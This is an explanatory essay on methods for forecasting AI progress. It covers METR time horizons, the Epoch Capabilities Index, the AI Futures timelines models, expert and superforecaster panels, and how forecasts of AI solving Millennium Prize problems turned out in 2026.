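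Structured analogies should be harder to use with a new technology. Green and Armstrong asked experts for analogies to conflicts that were mostly ordinary disputes over pay and business, yet in nearly a third of the forecasts the expert couldn't think of one. Those forecasts were right 34 per cent of the time. Role-play doesn't need a precedent, but the players need a description of the situation, and with a new technology that description includes guesses about what the technology can do.

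One way to deal with this is to write several descriptions. To forecast whether AI companies would match a competitor's pause in training, an organiser could tell some groups that the next model will be only slightly better, and others that it will be able to do most AI research by itself. If both sets of groups usually refuse to pause, the forecast doesn't depend much on settling the technical question first, but it does if only the second set refuses. The forecast may still be wrong, as in the artists' sit-in, where the government made a decision that few people expected and only 29 per cent of the role-play groups predicted it.

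## How to forecast a technology's progress from trends and models

To predict how capable a technology will be by a certain date, analysts usually begin by extending a trend:

1. Choose a measure that matters for the decision and that people can take in the same way year after year.
2. Fit a curve to the past values and extend it. If the measure keeps doubling in equal periods, its logarithm rises in a straight line, and the forecast needs only a starting value and a doubling time.
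3. Write down beforehand what would break the trend, such as a shortage of chips, or a test on which the best models already score close to the maximum.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, produces the measure that AI forecasters rely on most. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals do most of the tasks, which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

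p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the AI model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. It measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, and the model usually finishes them several times faster.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, according to the internet forum post *tdko's Shortform* (2025). These two figures determine the curve, with b at about 0.8. If the curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5 would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50 per cent is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work. METR replies that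 the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates. That is a good reason to use the trend to measure how fast models are improving, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a model is ready for a job.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the doubling time.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
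| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The change from 165 to 131 days came mostly from the choice of tasks. With the new set, METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent.

AI performance is hardest to measure on long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, reached about 16 hours, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything higher with its tasks.

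In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

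### How much the doubling time matters

The time needed to reach a target is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(target/start). Going from 10-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, or about a month of work, takes four doublings. Those four doublings would take 28 months if the doubling time is seven months, 16 months if it is four months, and just under a year if it is 89 days.

The starting value can matter as much. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings. If two analysts started from opposite ends of it and both assumed a doubling time of four months, their predicted dates for every later milestone would differ by about 15 months.

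In March 2025 METR projected that AI would be able to complete month-long tasks, which it defined as 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031, as Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported. If we start from 16-hour tasks in April 2026, reaching 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. AI would get there around the middle of 2027 if task length doubles every four months, and in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven. Even the slower rate now gives a date earlier than METR's original range, because the length of tasks AI can complete has since grown faster than METR's long-run trend.

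Successive doublings of an AI model's time horizon may not be equally hard. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that, for AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models covered most of this easier range between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024.

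This could make a trend that starts in 2023 or 2024 look too fast, but growth did not slow afterwards. The increase from o1's 40 minutes to Mythos Preview's 16 hours amounts to 4.6 doublings in 16 months, or one every three and a half months. A doubling time of four months is therefore better supported than one of seven for forecasting the next year or two.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). The index estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, and scores can keep rising after models have mastered the easier ones. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, November 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, against 169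 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a week later, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026).

Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. A point is hard to interpret on its own, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days, which matches METR's figure of 131. This agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation of the trend, because the rule is based on models that METR had already measured.

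### Trends in real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because each is self-contained and nearly all can be checked automatically for success. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are so unrealistic, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that the graph is almost worthless as evidence that AI will soon replace office workers.

Records from inside AI companies provide a partial check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed its researchers' tasks by themselves. From March to October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent when writing the code that runs finished models.

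Naam calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons people infer from the ECI and METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

He makes a strong case that benchmark horizons exaggerate what AI can do unsupervised at work. The evidence on pace is more mixed. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could handle at these lower success rates more than doubled in seven months. But the mix of tasks may also have changed, since *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions OpenAI's warning that employees may hand over different work as the models improve.

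A measure based on cost gives a different picture. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person and an AI model would achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people had spent about $2,500 on each 1 per cent gain in speed. The six AI models tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, so on larger budgets people achieved more for the money. The test covered only one task and models from before the autumn of 2026, but the task involves improving AI, and forecasts of the fastest progress depend on AI being able to do that.

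### Models with a mechanism

Extending a trend assumes that whatever drove it will continue as before. AI could break this assumption by speeding up AI research. To account for that, a forecaster has to model how research works.

The timelines model for *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast when a *superhuman coder* would arrive. This is an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended METR's time-horizon trend to the level that the forecasters thought such a system would need. Another estimated when AI would master a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for each gap between those tests and real work. Both versions moved the date earlier to account for AI speeding up research in the meantime.

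The forecasters also gave weight to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than its predecessor. Ten doublings then take 26 months, instead of 40 at a constant rate. The full series of doubling times, 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + …, adds up to 40 months, so the projected horizon becomes infinite at that point, whatever its starting length.

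A defender can answer that an AI system as good as people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, but the date then depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure, which nobody has measured. METR compared an exponential with a hyperbola, another curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and found that the exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better.

In December 2025 the project replaced this with the AI Futures Model, which represents research as a loop:

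1. A company divides its computing power between training models and running experiments.
2. Human and AI coders carry out the experiments. *Research taste*, or skill at choosing experiments, affects how much the company learns from each.
3. The results improve its software, so the same chips achieve more. *Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by this efficiency.
4. More effective compute produces more capable models, which take over more of the coding and eventually the choice of experiments.

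Progress accelerates if the extra research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements, and slows if the supply of chips or researchers grows more slowly. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) reports central dates of May 2031 for an *automated coder* and July 2034 for superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI system so valuable that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

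Some of the model's inputs come from measurements, but the ones that matter most are judgements.

| Input | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| Past time horizons | METR's measurements |
| Current doubling time | Judged from those measurements |
| Horizon an automated coder needs | Judged |
| Whether doublings get faster | Judged |
| How much AI already speeds up coding | Judged from surveys and an experiment |

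*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much such judgements can change. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut the 80 per cent horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. From a one-hour horizon, and without any feedback, the old estimates give a wait of 69 months and the new ones 44.

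Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If uplift is u today, U is the level that an automated coder would provide, and u − 1 doubles every d months, the wait is:

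d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's values in August 2026 were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The lowest figures in his evidence for the current uplift, 1.04 to 1.2, came from an experiment by METR, which thought them too low because enthusiasts had avoided taking part. The highest, an average of 4, came from a survey of Anthropic's staff. The date moves to May 2029 with u = 1.2 and to September 2027 with u = 4.

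Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the inputs for each forecast.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made checkable predictions, with dates and numbers. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found in February that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event forecast for January 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen 32 months after publication, near the end of 2027.

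In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, reached 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion months later than in the scenario.

The result for time horizons depends on the curve used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve on the project's published graph, which contained an error. In 2025, a commenter in tdo's forum thread noticed that the published curve reached four hours by the end of that year, and called GPT-5's 25-minute time horizon strong evidence against faster-than-exponential growth. GPT-5's result was evidence against the published curve, but much weaker evidence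 against the original model.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the project averaged within categories before averaging across them. A simple average of all 15 is 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent.

Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in a note added in July, and by August they and Halstead put it at 70 to 90 per cent. Meanwhile, their median dates for an automated coder had moved by about two years.

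| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Lifland's August forecast also had an 80 per cent interval from June 2027 to October 2070, which the median alone does not show.

### The surprise of November 2026

In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks there. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

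In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have, a speed reached five months earlier than *AI 2027* had projected. Three months before, even the version of their model with Kokotajlo's inputs had put the chance of this at under 4 per cent. The model had predicted slower progress than occurred, and they could not firmly establish why. They all now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows its development.

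Outsiders can't check much of the evidence for this change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic did this to keep details from competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that data from the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, and that a lasting acceleration is much clearer when the unreleased models are included.

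OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. On its internal version of the index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 per cent more than Epoch's 14. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to increased spending and other inputs. Anthropic's acceleration is well supported, but there is less public evidence on how much of it AI caused and whether other companies will see the same, and the new forecasts depend on both.

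### Rival forecasts

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, worked with the *AI 2027* team on the original timelines but forecast that a superhuman coder would arrive in 2032. It expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), written a year later, moved the date to 2031. It finds many parallels between the scenario and actual events, including the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies and a model that became skilled at hacking as a by-product of learning to code.

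FutureSearch acknowledges that a story is hard to score because nobody can count how many of its details were right. This difficulty makes its small revision defensible. A government feud with an AI company can closely resemble the plot but provide little evidence about when AI will outdo the best engineers.

Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025.

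| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 41% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 81% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 73% |
| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

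The forecasts of benchmark scores were fairly good, while those for revenue and public concern were off by factors of two and three. People who expected machines to outdo workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later, so a good one-year record on benchmarks doesn't show which group is right about the long run.

### The longer record

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared past technology forecasts with what happened and looked at nine possible influences on accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation, rather than qualitative ones, and when they were short-range. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen at all,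 while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested formulas on the costs of 62 technologies by fitting each formula to early data and predicting later costs. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, predicted best. A formula in which cost falls exponentially over time, as in Moore's law for computer chips, did almost as well. Errors grew with the length of the forecast. These results support extending a trend in cost or performance by a few years well. They support forecasting a threshold, such as an automated coder, less well, because someone still has to judge where on the trend the threshold lies.

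The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, provides a smaller record for AI itself. Since 2018 it has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions, of which 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. Many of the misses got the direction right but the timing wrong. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which did happen, but later. If partly right predictions count as half, those made up to 2024 scored 63 per cent on AI research and 38 per cent on geopolitics, though only four were about geopolitics.

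### What a capability trend leaves out

A time horizon or an ECI score describes what a model can do when someone gives it a task, but doesn't show whether anyone will give it one. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that companies won't hand work over just because a model sets a new record.

Harm can still arrive sooner than people who follow benchmarks expect. The median forecaster in the 2025 survey gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high that year, but it did. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give useful help to people without expert training.

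The same capability can be much more dangerous in some hands than in others. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave the model to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft and Google, to help them defend their systems. If it had published the model's weights instead, the model's time horizon would have been the same, but attackers could have started looking for flaws on the same day as defenders. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, estimated that competitors could have similar models within six to eighteen months. To judge the threat, an analyst would need to know how many of the flaws software companies could repair in that time.

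## How to obtain probabilities from forecasters and experts

Some questions have no trend to extend, and even trend models depend on judgements, such as how long a task an AI system must handle before it can replace a software engineer. An analyst can collect such judgements from a group. Forecasting tournaments have settled on a fairly standard procedure:

1. Write a question that names the event, the deadline and who will decide whether it happened.
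2. Have each person give a probability before seeing anyone else's.
3. Have them write down their reasons.
4. Let them read one another's reasons and revise.
5. Combine the final estimates, usually by taking the median.
6. When the answer comes in, score everyone and keep the scores.

The experts who advised on swine flu in 1976 skipped nearly all of this, and never compared the odds they privately had in mind.

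### Writing the question

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Since June 2025 it has regularly surveyed more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The researchers had to discard a question about AI tutors in schools because so many people had misread it.

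The Forecasting Research Institute misreported the answers to another question, which asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, and would then answer 25 per cent. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the error, and the institute corrected it.

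A precise question can also miss what the decision-maker needs to know. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, the tournaments run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm favoured questions that were easy to write and settle, at the expense of policy relevance. For example, a minister may want to know whether AI will help terrorists. Forecasters can estimate how likely a company is to raise its published risk rating by a certain date, but someone still has to argue that the rating is a useful indicator of the terrorist threat.

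### Why combining estimates helps

Suppose five people put the chance of an event at 2, 5, 10, 20 and 60 per cent. The mean is about 19 per cent, and the median is 10. The median would stay at 10 even if the most alarmed person said 99 instead of 60, which is one reason organisers like to use the median.

The benefit of combining is easiest to calculate for the mean. If p̄ is the mean of the estimates pᵢ, and x is 1 or 0 depending on the outcome, then:

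(p̄ − x)² = average of (pᵢ − x)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The Brier score of the averaged forecast equals the average member's score minus the variance of the estimates. If two people say 20 and 60 per cent and the event happens, they score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40. Their mean forecast, 40 per cent, scores 0.36. If both had said 40 per cent, averaging their forecasts would not have lowered the score.

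People should estimate independently before they talk, because someone who copies a confident colleague adds no information. Averaging their estimates removes errors that point in different directions, but if everyone underestimates a technology, the average will also be too low.

### Starting from the record and correcting it

Forecasters usually use history in the form of a base rate or a recent trend. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he estimated the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. He first checked the definitions and whether the organisers had calculated the starting figure, 0.27 per cent in late 2024, the same way they would calculate the answer. The figures he found suggested that the share was doubling each year. Three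 doublings give 2.2 per cent in 2027, and six give 17.3 per cent in 2030.

Mayland then took the inside view and looked for reasons this case might depart from the trend. He used a *pre-mortem*, which means imagining that the forecast has failed and asking why. Tesla might suddenly turn many existing cars into driverless taxis, or an accident might lead to tighter regulation. Neither seemed likely enough to change his numbers.

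The median expert had expected 7.3 per cent of American trips in 2027. By November 2026 Waymo, the largest operator, was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026). That is about 0.5 per cent of American trips if the total has not changed since 2024. The share would have to quadruple to reach Mayland's figure and grow about fourteenfold to reach the experts' median.

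### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. On AI they mostly couldn't. After months of discussion, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent.

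By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises them. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on four tests of AI.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
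| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts' was (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. The worst possible score is 1, and a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Both groups did very badly, and their scores were fairly close even though the experts had thought the result almost four times as likely.

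The ratio between the two groups' probabilities is a better guide to whom to trust on AI. Someone who trusted both groups equally before the Olympiad result should favour the experts by 3.7 to 1 after it. The four tests are not independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this explains much of all four results. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, therefore favours the experts far too strongly.

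The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both climate technology and AI, so their better record on AI may be partly due to a general optimism about technology.

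Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock had found much the same in *Expert Political Judgment*. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

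The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would still have failed to predict the Olympiad gold medal.

Accuracy on these short-range questions didn't show whose estimate of extinction risk to believe, because the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't show this either, since someone can be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about whether it will kill people.

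### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, by the summer of 2025, when the organisers of an expert panel asked whether AI would solve another or "substantially assist" in doing so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the forecasts of 277 experts. Their median probability was 10 per cent by the end of 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040.

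Many people with low forecasts cited the base rate of one solution in 25 years. If the yearly chance is 1 in 25, the chance of at least one solution in t years is 1 − (24/25)ᵗ. Mayland thought one solution in about a hundred years was closer to the truth, because most of the problems are much older than the prize. The table compares the forecasts with what each rate implies.

| By the end of | Median expert | One in 25 years | One in 100 years | Mayland's forecast |
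| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10% | 9% | 2% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 19% | 5% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 46% | 14% | 80% |

The experts' medians for 2027 and 2030 are almost exactly what the 25-year rate implies. This may be a coincidence, since a quarter of the experts gave a probability of 50 per cent or more by 2030 and another quarter gave 10 per cent or less. The base rate also covers solutions by anyone, and almost all past attempts were by humans, while the question was about AI.

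People with low forecasts had other arguments too. One mathematician pointed out that gifted teenagers can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon using known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several doubted that language models could ever produce the new concepts needed. Many people with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems, perhaps within a year and a half.

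Mayland gave Hassabis's statement a lot of weight, and suspected that other panellists had not seen it. Exchanging reasons is meant to close such gaps in information. The statement was hard to judge because the head of an AI company knows things that outsiders don't, but also has an interest in promising a breakthrough.

### How the forecast turned out

On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, largely on their own. Hassabis was wrong about the company, but his date was off by only about two months.

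Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. He had developed it with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and members of the Lean community confirmed the next day that it was correct.

Under the terms Murphy and colleagues print, the panel's question resolves as "yes" by 2027 only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people who testify to substantial AI assistance have found one. Without such a report, it resolves as "no". Assistance counts as substantial if a majority of five specialists agree that the AI-assisted part is original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

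Clay's prize rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted. If the organisers wait for Clay to apply those rules, neither solution can count before the autumn of 2028, and the answer for 2027 will be "no". The median expert's forecast of 10 per cent would then earn an excellent score of 0.01. If a less formal statement from Clay is enough, the answer could be "yes", and the same forecast would score 0.81.

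Clay has already made statements that might count. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, it described the Navier–Stokes problem as "apparently" settled, but in late November it still listed both that problem and the Riemann hypothesis as "active", according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Clay's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

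The Navier–Stokes result raises another question of wording. OpenAI's construction relies on an outside force acting on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows. Scientific American explains that the problem as written is solved, but that many experts had imagined it without such a force, and some may call this a loophole.

Mayland gave only 2 per cent for 2027 because he had noticed the two-year rule, so his figure reflected the Clay Institute's timetable. A policymaker who read it as a forecast of what AI could do would have concluded that a breakthrough was almost out of the question, yet Mayland put the chance by 2030 at 40 per cent. Different terms can also explain why another group looked much more doubtful. Seventeen people on the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a median date of December 2035 for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), but that question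 requires an AI system working independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal.

### What a single case can show

Events that a good forecaster rates 10 per cent likely should happen one time in ten, so one event can't show that 10 per cent was a bad estimate. It can change how much to trust one forecaster relative to another. For 2027, the bottom quarter of experts gave 3 per cent or less and the top quarter gave 20 per cent or more. Leaving aside the dispute over terms, a solution by then would favour a forecaster who said 20 per cent over one who said 3 per cent by nearly seven to one. That is a substantial shift, but someone with strong reasons to distrust the forecaster who said 20 per cent could reasonably still distrust them somewhat.

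The events are much stronger evidence against some of the reasons. Anyone who argued that language models could not do original mathematics at this level was wrong, whatever probability they gave. The 25-year base rate has also failed. If solutions still arrived at that rate, the chance of two or more in the fourteen months after the survey would have been about 1 in 900. AI helped produce both solutions, so they are not independent, but a common cause is what one would expect if the old rate no longer applied.

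Low forecasts about other effects of AI may still be right. A computer can check a mathematical proof in a day, and no regulator or customer has to approve it. Other fields can be very different, as the slow growth of driverless taxis shows.

### The panel's revisions in 2026

The panel had underestimated AI in an earlier survey. In late 2025 the median expert forecast that the best model would solve 14 per cent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this was 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved 3 of them, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

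The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares how the same people answered a question about AI's impact by 2040 in the first survey and again in April and May 2026. On the survey's scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17.

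The same survey covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050. This implies roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. Modellers at the AI Futures Project now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, which is a narrower achievement but still suggests that they expect much faster progress.

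The panel's experts expected the longest 80 per cent time horizon on METR's tests to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The panel also answered before the mathematical results of the autumn, so its answers are probably a poor guide to what its members think now.

### AI systems as forecasters

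Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI forecasting systems, or bots, answer the same questions as ten professional forecasters. It combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one team forecast and those of the professionals into another. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
| --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
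| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) finds the latest gap far too small to distinguish from luck. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, AFP, October 2026). The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He now works with a company that builds such systems.

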